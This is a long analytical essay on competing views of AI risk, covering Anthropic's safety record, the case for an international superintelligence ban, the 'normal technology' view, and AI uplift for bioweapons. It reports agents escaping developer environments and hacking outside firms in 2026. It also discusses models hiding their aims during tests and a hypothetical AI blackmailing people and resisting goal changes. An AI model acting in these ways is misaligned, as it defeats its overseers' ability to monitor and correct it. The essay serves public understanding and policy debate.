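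Suppose a virus escapes and the total number of infections doubles every four days. Governments need 20 days after they detect it to organize a response. If doctors first notice the outbreak on day 60, about 33,000 people have caught the virus, and about a million will have caught it by the time the response begins. If the sewage network detects it on day 40, the response begins on day 60, with about 33,000 infections. The 20 days of extra warning would prevent about 97% of the infections that would otherwise occur before governments act.

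But if governments took 40 days to respond instead of 20, a million people would catch the virus despite the earlier warning. Amodei also thinks defence is limited, because a pathogen spreads on its own, while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organize quickly, which they rarely manage. He supports early detection, air purification and faster vaccines, but for now would rely mainly on preventing attacks. Anthropic runs extra filters to catch requests related to biological weapons. On some models, the filters add close to 5% to the cost of answering users. Some competitors have added filters too, but no rule requires them to, and Amodei worries that companies will drop their filters to save money.

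### Telling protective from dangerous technology

Detecting pathogens is one of the easier cases, since few people would call it dangerous. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that anyone can sort most new technologies so neatly. For example, a country with a good missile shield has less to fear from nuclear retaliation and might be more willing to strike first, which is why many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme would make nuclear war more likely. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who gives it to friendly troops before releasing the disease.

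Well-informed people also disagree about these cases, even though each side finds the answer obvious. Nielsen has heard some people say that implants connecting brains to computers are clearly protective, because they might help people keep up with superintelligence. Others were equally sure that the implants are dangerous, because a company or government could use them to influence people's thoughts. Bostrom's own list from 2002, for example, recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help people defend themselves against tiny self-replicating machines, which were then a prominent fear. It also recommended surveillance, which many people regard as a tool of tyranny.

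Nielsen thinks the sorting is often reasonably clear for existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, but much harder for the long-run effects of new ones. The idea is meant for new technologies, though, and funders are already using it to decide what to support. He suggests asking independent people with varied backgrounds to judge each line of work and reassess it as circumstances change. Reassessment would help with the sewage network, because funders could check each year whether its data were more useful to defenders than to attackers. It would help less with an AI advance that nobody can withdraw once it has spread.

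He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban that won't stop everyone is still worth having, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop, even without an outright ban. He also notes that differential development tries to solve the problems of technology with more technology, which gives more power to the people who build it.

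Nielsen's sharpest criticism applies to AI companies, which often say they must build more capable systems to learn how to make them safe. He agrees that this may help with aligning a particular system. But frontier AI that takes an enormous team to build today may take a tiny team a few years later, and that team may not care about safety. A company could therefore make its own model safe and still, by advancing the field, help others build unsafe ones.

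### Whether the argument excuses racing

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a broad group of public figures accused the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement* of doing what it warns against. The statement says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, which could put too much power in a few hands or produce AI that people cannot control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety promises and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

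The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, led the effort. The center called the signers a "rare coalition" in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and three mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal. The founder of the campaign group PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who started the e/acc movement, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything" but recognize the danger of a company that confuses its own dominance with the greater good (quoted in Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026).

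The signers disagree too much for their signatures to count as support for any one alternative. One, who campaigns for a pause, wants Anthropic to stop, while another, Verdon, wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Some signers also lead or helped found other AI companies. The statement's specific charges deserve more attention than its signers' fame. According to Constantin, the organizers say that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that it lobbied to weaken safety bills, and that in February it dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals kept going.

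Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, after Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of complaints. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei said that many of the complaints described consequences of Anthropic's long-standing strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". The strategy is to show that AI can be built responsibly, which puts pressure on competitors to do the same. He said this pressure was far stronger when the company was at the frontier.

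"I'm proud of our track record and stand by it," he wrote. He listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, such as strict biological filters, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's Senate Bill 53 than the one that passed, which conflicts with the view that the company only weakens bills. He defended the changes to its safety policy as necessary for flexibility, but conceded that it could have handled some things better, including a letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that blamed a faulty setup for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders.

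Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, accepts that these decisions were costly, though he thinks other pressures forced Anthropic to make several of them. It is less clear whether competitors have followed its example. Some adopted biological filters and parts of its training method. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that companies were backing away from their promises, and that several that had broadly prohibited military work now sought it. Nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic, so neither fact settles whether the race to the top works.

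The dropped promise to pause is harder to explain away as a management detail. By Amodei's reasoning, a company that stopped alone would achieve little, because its rivals would soon catch up. But that reasoning applies at every stage of the race, however dangerous the next model looks. Karnofsky's plan needs leaders who will sometimes risk losing their lead, but Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House agreed its voluntary accord with AI companies.

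In June, Amodei proposed an outside body with the power to block a release, which would take that decision away from the company. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that later leaked, was less reassuring because, according to Calvin, it would override important state laws and set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the bill better. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

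## The case for stopping before superintelligence

Another group thinks that no developer, however careful, should build superintelligence yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. They predict that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it, and that everyone on Earth will then die. If they are right, a responsible company would gain nothing by building it first.

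*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* limits its prediction to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI, in a passage quoted in Lawfare's review. People might therefore build it safely one day, after much more research.

### How training could produce the wrong goals

The argument starts with how developers make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but nobody writes out what a language model should do in each situation. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that developers begin with billions of random numbers, called weights, which an automated process adjusts slightly, billions of times, to make good answers more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant with soil and sunlight while knowing little about its DNA. Developers can look up every weight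 and still be unable to predict what the model will do in unfamiliar conditions.

Training also shapes behaviour directly and goals only indirectly. Early humans who enjoyed sweet food were more likely to survive, because sweet food was rich in energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Enjoying sweetness helped people survive only while they had little control over what they ate. Similarly, a model trained to win people's approval might behave well until it had enough power to drug them into expressing happiness.

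Researchers have seen a harmless version of this. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes an AI that developers trained to win a simple video-game race. The AI learned to go for a shiny coin that always lay along the way. When the coin appeared off the shortest route, the AI kept veering towards it and sometimes lost.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that very few of the goals training could produce are compatible with human survival. A superintelligence could destroy people without hating them. Most people wish orangutans well, yet people still clear their forests for the land. Yudkowsky and Soares are also confident that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humans, just as anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without predicting its moves. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas an AI would start in data centres that people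 own and can switch off. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could pay, persuade or blackmail people into helping it, and hack the systems that run essential services.

### Only one attempt

Engineers make aeroplanes safer by investigating crashes and fixing the faults they find. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could do this with superintelligence, because the first serious failure would kill everyone, including the engineers. They distinguish the period before AI can kill everyone or resist changes to its goals from the period after, when any attempt would succeed, so the AI must never make one. They say developers have to work out their safety methods in the first period, and those methods have to work on the first try in the second.

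*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, asks readers to imagine testing a co-worker, Bob, before making him dictator of the country. They could appoint him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abused the position. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could throw him out, so good behaviour there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

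Researchers could instead trick a weaker AI into believing it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI people can fool differs from one that has built a real weapon and understands it in detail. Researchers could also try to read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do. That would require a theory of how its mind changes as it grows more capable, and nobody could test the theory fully until the AI had the power to kill them. Having several superintelligences police one another has the same problem, since it would also have to work the first time.

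They draw a parallel with Newton's physics, which passed a huge number of tests before anyone found that it breaks down near the speed of light. One of the few early hints was a tiny discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. A regulator who refused to approve a very fast spacecraft because of that discrepancy would have been right, even though the scientists of the day would have found the decision absurd.

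### What weaker systems can teach

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, separating two claims that he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates. Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he disagrees that people can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. The book's defenders answer that they consider earlier work insufficient rather than useless. Both sides therefore accept that there will be a first real test, but they disagree about how well earlier lessons will carry over to it.

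An alignment researcher argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that lessons from weaker AI systems will carry over fairly well to stronger ones, because AI improves gradually and at different rates in different skills. Bob, a hypothetical AI, would first do an intern's work, then manage a team, then perhaps run a real town and a province. Each generation of Bobs would have to hide its intentions perfectly, while still making mistakes at other tasks, for the last one to take everyone by surprise. The researcher instead expects increasingly large failures along the way. People might explain these away and still end in disaster, but they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

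One reply in the same discussion is that even gradual progress can cross the line from failures people learn from to a failure that kills them. Another is that the warnings might stop too soon. Suppose the fifth generation of models is the first that can reliably hide its aims, and the eighth is the first that could take over. Researchers would catch misbehaviour in the first four generations and fix it. The next three would pass every test, and nobody could tell whether the fixes had worked or the models were hiding their aims until they could take over.

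The alignment researcher doubts that a fifth-generation model would do nothing so that an eighth-generation model could take over. It might if models of different generations shared the same aims, but otherwise some would probably act early and give themselves away. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Clara Collier, who reviewed the book, also says she thinks its story depends on a radical jump in ability between earlier systems and the first human-level AI.

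Some critics, including Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that no evidence could count against the book. One of the book's defenders named some results that would be reassuring, such as near-zero failure rates on safety tests or a complete explanation of how the tiny early language model GPT-2 Small works, but added that even these would probably not change their overall view.

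So far the critics' prediction about early failures looks right. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal environments in the summer of 2026 did serious damage without killing anyone, and people found out. Such warnings help only if developers fix the underlying cause, and a company racing its competitors has good reason to fix only the symptom and continue development.

The one-attempt argument therefore shows that the last step will always involve some untested risk, but not how large that risk is. As a commenter on the non-review pointed out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so new conditions do not always cause failure. The book's near-certainty also depends on the claim that alignment methods will transfer badly to much more capable AI, and there is much less evidence for that.

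### An international ban

A ban might still make sense if the risk were much lower. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, since in fields such as nuclear power governments act on risks hundreds of times less likely. The four researchers, who work at MIRI, propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, which other countries would join.

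Inspectors would enforce the proposal mainly by controlling chips, which are easier to find than software. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposal, Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them with machines that only ASML produces. The limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Using today's models | Allowed, with monitoring of large groups of chips |
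| Training with up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars | Allowed, with special permission for some training |
| Research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Controlled or banned |

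These limits are strict. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed maximum. A tool like the one in the Swedish mammography trial would probably stay legal, but nobody could train a more capable general model to run a laboratory. Scher and colleagues accept that people would lose some benefits.

Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored building. Each H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hidden group of that size would be too slow to help a cheater much.

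Controlling chips would not be enough for long, because better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level that inspectors would monitor. Home computers might eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues want to limit research partly to avoid monitoring home computers, which they consider morally undesirable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check on them.

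The halt could last for decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a long record of solving problems and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would start the halt soon because nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first dangerous one. If developers trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, inspectors would have to control its use as well as any new training. Such control may already be necessary for the two Anthropic models whose hacking abilities worried the US government.

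### Surveillance and force

A government that tracks chips, inspects data centres and questions researchers could use the same powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is worse, because if a company managed to align a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control would reduce the risk of abuse.

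The comparison with a company's leaders matters only if someone can align a superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues doubt anyone will do so in time. They expect extinction if alignment fails, so they prefer the ban whether or not alignment succeeds. Someone has much less reason to accept the surveillance if they think that alignment will probably succeed and that courts and voters could restrain the company that achieved it.

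As a last resort, the proposal also allows states to launch cyberattacks or military strikes on a facility developing superintelligence, provided they explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the work stops. MIRI argues that frightened states might attack anyway, and that inspections and a way to settle disputes would give them alternatives. However, the council that confirms violations would at first consist of the United States and China and act only by unanimous consent. Either country could presumably block a finding against itself, so the agreement would be hardest to enforce against the two countries best able to break it.

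Earlier treaties offer only partial reassurance. Countries have banned chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind soldiers. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the book's website, credits the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. The world has survived those failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not survive a single failure with superintelligence. Their treaty would therefore have to work better than the precedents they cite.

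A ban that doesn't cover every developer could also make things worse. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose criticism and later comments appear in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, warns that stopping the leaders would let others catch up, so more developers would be racing if work resumed. Scher and colleagues' estimates support him. If only the United States stopped, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues conclude the ban has to be global, although they admit the political will for one does not yet exist.

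MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and would rather pursue many smaller measures, including ways to slow AI down at the most dangerous stage. He also worries that calls for a ban drive away potential allies. He spoke to someone who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety but took the field to mean stopping AI, which they thought was foolish. One commenter asked how the smaller measures would add up to several decades of delay, or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone. MacAskill's answer depends on his lower estimate of the risk, since modest measures may be enough if alignment is only moderately hard.

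### The Statement on Superintelligence

Many people who would not go as far as Yudkowsky and Soares have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, announced in October 2025 in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A person can sign without believing that extinction is likely, and the second condition would give the public a say even if the scientists were satisfied.

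The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Meghan, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders also signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 71,390 signatures.

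The statement leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus and how anyone would enforce the ban. The ban would also cover only superintelligence itself, so a company could keep training stronger models and claim that it had not reached that threshold. Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier because nobody knows where the threshold is.

Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64% of people agreed with the statement and only 5% supported the status quo, in 2025 polling by the statement's organizers, who are campaigning for the ban. It is also easy to agree that a dangerous technology should wait until it is safe. The question did not cover whether people would accept inspectors in data centres, limits on research or military strikes to enforce the wait.

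## The case that AI is an ordinary technology

Most people in the three camps described so far expect very capable AI to change the world within a few years of its arrival. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out a different view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They still consider AI a major technology, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But he and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence makes little sense, and that people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

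### Why adoption could take decades

The argument separates four stages that people often run together when they talk about AI progress.

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Scientists work out how electromagnetism behaves | Researchers develop large language models | Shortage of chips, attachment to established ideas |
| Innovation | Engineers build motors for factories | A company builds a tool that drafts hospital letters | Making a product reliable takes longer than making it work |
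| Adoption | One factory buys a motor | One hospital starts using the tool | Staff have to learn it and change their habits |
| Diffusion | Industry reorganizes around electric power | Health services change jobs, rules and liability | Laws and institutions change slowly |

Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which required new buildings, new kinds of training and more independence for workers. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures.

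The need for safety slows the adoption of AI further. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop because their mistakes can kill people.

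Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that having access to a model is different from using it. A company can now offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but use can lag far behind. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day, though habits may have changed since then.

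*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. The same forecasters produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. The disagreement depends largely on whether a capable enough AI could itself remove the obstacles that would slow it down. It might guide a company through complex regulations in an afternoon, but it could not finish a five-year drug trial in a week unless regulators accepted simulations in place of patients.

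### What the economy shows so far

In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on them was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but most of the money went on imported equipment, which does not add to American output. Including the effect of the stock market boom brings the total increase in GDP to about 0.6%.

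These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, not the effect of using it. A data centre would raise GDP during construction even if nobody ever switched it on. Furman left productivity out of the estimate and calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large".

In July he had suggested that AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026). He said that most firms were not yet using AI on a large scale, that some had become less productive while they worked out how to use it, and that perhaps 10% had made large gains. He expected productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, which would double output per hour in 28 years instead of 47. At the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for, it would double in just over seven years.

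In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve, found that AI adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

All this fits what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. It is weaker evidence against a sudden takeoff, because people who expect one would also expect modest economic effects before it begins.

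### Hard problems solved in days

Research has moved much faster than the economy. In ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and solved a series of smaller problems, some for a 16-year-old working on her laptop. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that people still choose the problems and suggest the first approaches. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covers two proofs of another longstanding conjecture, VP versus VNP, which concerns how much calculation certain algebraic problems require.

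In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years ago, colleagues sceptical of an AI takeover would have told people to start worrying when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics. He thinks those signs have now appeared, and he has no patience with sceptics who respond by choosing new warning signs.

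Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that no breakthrough should make anyone doubt their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. This argument works fairly well for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and research needs no clinical trials. But they had also expected AI to far surpass people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, and research mathematics increasingly looks like one of them.

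They have since become more interested in recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere near achieving it and that it would not produce superintelligence anyway. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. By July 2026 Narayanan was describing their framework as correct "unless and until" there was a sharp break with the past, such as self-improvement.

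In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organization whose work will include measuring progress towards it. The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. This result supports their view for now, and they plan to repeat the test with better models.

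### Why people would stay in control

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to outwit anyone who tries to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor think comparing AI's intelligence with that of humans is misleading, because power is what matters, and people get most of their power from tools. An engineer today has much the same brain as someone in the Stone Age but can dam a river. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI alone with people using AI. They doubt that AI alone would do much better, except in a few fields where speed is decisive, such as chess.

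As tests of their view, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that nothing in evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that skilled teams with good data and simple software are already close to the limit of accuracy, because much of the remaining error is due to chance.

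If AI is an ordinary technology, keeping control of it is mostly a matter of engineering and management. For example, a company could let an AI agent prepare payments but not send them, have a simpler program block unusual transfers, and audit the agent's work every month. Asking a person to approve every step would work badly, because that person would soon approve everything without looking.

Companies often have commercial reasons to be careful too. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads in self-driving cars, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that markets did much less to restrain social media companies, because a harm such as a teenager's depression is hard to trace to a particular product.

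They also argue that an AI that took orders too literally would fail long before anyone gave it real power. If a robot stole paper clips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would switch it off. But an AI could pass every test by behaving well only while it was being tested. They call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect AI to help detect it.

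"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that more research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this to an asteroid that had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project objects to giving a risk low priority on these grounds. An uncertain danger can justify preparation as well as research, especially if the measurements might not arrive in time.

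The incidents of summer 2026 pose a problem for the view that AI is an ordinary technology. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, which leaves many chances to intervene. But the agents that hacked outside companies escaped from their developers' internal environments, so no customer or industry regulator could test them first. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a failure of computer security, which engineers know how to improve.

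### Strengthening defences instead of restricting AI

To deal with misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means strengthening defences throughout society so that it can withstand and recover from harm. They oppose most efforts to limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on publishing a model's weights.

Suppose a fraudster asks a model to write a friendly email to a company's accountant. The model lacks the information to distinguish marketing from theft, so rules strict enough to stop the fraudster would also block honest users. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Restricting AI to a few companies could also make society more fragile. If thousands of businesses relied on the same model, one flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft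 Windows in the 2000s.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. He accepts that its economic effects have been gradual but thinks its dangers are unusual enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in a second essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who can do harm without first reorganizing a company. They also accept that AI-assisted hacking puts schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

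Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They see no AI equivalent of enriched uranium, whose scarcity helps governments control nuclear weapons. The MIRI researchers who propose a ban would point to advanced chips, although they too expect developers to need fewer of them over time.

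A delay of a few months could still help defenders. If a hospital needs ten weeks to repair its software, a three-month delay before attackers get a new hacking tool is long enough. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders this kind of head start.

The larger difficulty is getting the defences built. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have invested too little in them, and that the US federal government is bad at the patient coordination they require. Resilience therefore faces the same problem that advocates of differential technological development start from, which is that too few customers will pay for defences.

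### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Critics also object that focusing on catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Sinha (2026) complains in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public debate and policy discussions in September 2026, as they seem to do about once a year. This objection doesn't depend on believing that AI will spread slowly, but it fits well with that view. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is an ordinary technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality and surveillance matter far more than a takeover.

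Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

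So ordinary readers seem able to worry about both. Politicians are more constrained, because a committee that uses its only hearing on AI to discuss extinction cannot use it to discuss biased hiring software. The experiments did not test the effect of this constraint. The second *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy, though other bodies may have taken them up. One of the events that set off the September debate was also a real hacking incident, so it is hard to dismiss the whole discussion as a distraction from present harm.

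### What would follow for steering

If AI is an ordinary technology, steering should focus on how people use it, and there will probably be decades to do it. A regulator would decide whether a hospital could let a model adjust patients' insulin, for example, but would not stop a developer from training a better model. Governments would also have to help useful AI spread by training workers and rewriting outdated rules. A pause would achieve little, and a ban would give more power to whoever controlled the exceptions.

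Many of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reports of accidents, would help whether or not their view of AI is right. Open models are the hard case, because publishing a model's weights spreads power and helps defenders but, as they acknowledge, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also advise governments to prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Publishing the weights of the most capable models seems to fail that test, because nobody can recall the copies.

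Several developments would count against their view. AI might consistently beat the best human teams at forecasting, hospitals and banks might hand over important decisions to AI within months and without much supervision, or productivity might grow by 10% a year. The most serious would be agents that ran whole research programmes and built more capable successors without waiting for people. Productivity figures would be the least useful warning, since statisticians publish them months after the events they measure, and a rapidly improving system could change a great deal in that time.

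## Whether AI could help a few people do mass harm

People who worry about misuse point out that people have rarely tried to kill on a huge scale. Very few want to, and most of those who do lack the skill. A virologist who can grow a dangerous virus has usually trained for years and has a career and colleagues to lose, while an angry loner may have the motive but not know where to begin. If AI supplied the skill, more people would have both the motive and the ability.

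Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10 million wants to cause mass death and one in 100,000 could make a biological weapon. If the two traits are unrelated, only one person in a trillion has both, so probably nobody among the world's eight billion people does. If AI raised the share who could make such a weapon to one in 1,000, there would be about one person with both traits at any time.

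Some groups have had skilled members, though. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, employed trained scientists and still failed in its attempts at biological weapons, before it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Such groups might need AI's help only with the steps they got wrong. The online post *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that AI will help experts before it helps novices, and that its help to experts matters more.

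### Advice, guidance and action

AI can give information, as a textbook does. It can also guide practical work, for instance by looking at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggesting what went wrong. AI agents can do part of the work themselves.

This last kind of help is the newest. Scientists use specialized AI tools to design proteins and other molecules, and using these tools normally takes expertise in both biology and programming. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that agents could choose the right tool, run it and interpret the results for someone who couldn't. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents could also help experts try out far more designs than before. By November 2026, OpenAI was testing how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry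 out alone (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

An attacker would still face large practical obstacles that a computer can't remove. They would have to get equipment and regulated materials, make difficult procedures work, produce enough of the pathogen and release it, all without being caught or infected. The second International AI Safety Report cites experts who argue that such obstacles are still significant for novices. The disagreement is about how large the obstacles are and how long they will last.

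### Trials of novices in the laboratory

AI models do very well on written tests of biology. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Written tests have since become less useful. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in these tests no longer reveal anything new about what models can do, although recent gains came mostly on hard tasks that may be relevant to real risks.

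A test score also can't show whether a beginner could use the answers. Researchers test this with uplift trials, in which one group gets AI, another gets only the internet, and both attempt the same task. The table draws on a list of these trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

| Year | Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
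| 2024 | Planning a biological attack on paper | 15 teams | No significant benefit from AI |
| 2025 | Laboratory work, run by Anthropic | 8 people | No evidence of benefit |
| 2025 | Laboratory work | 10 people | AI group did better, but the trial was too small to rule out chance |
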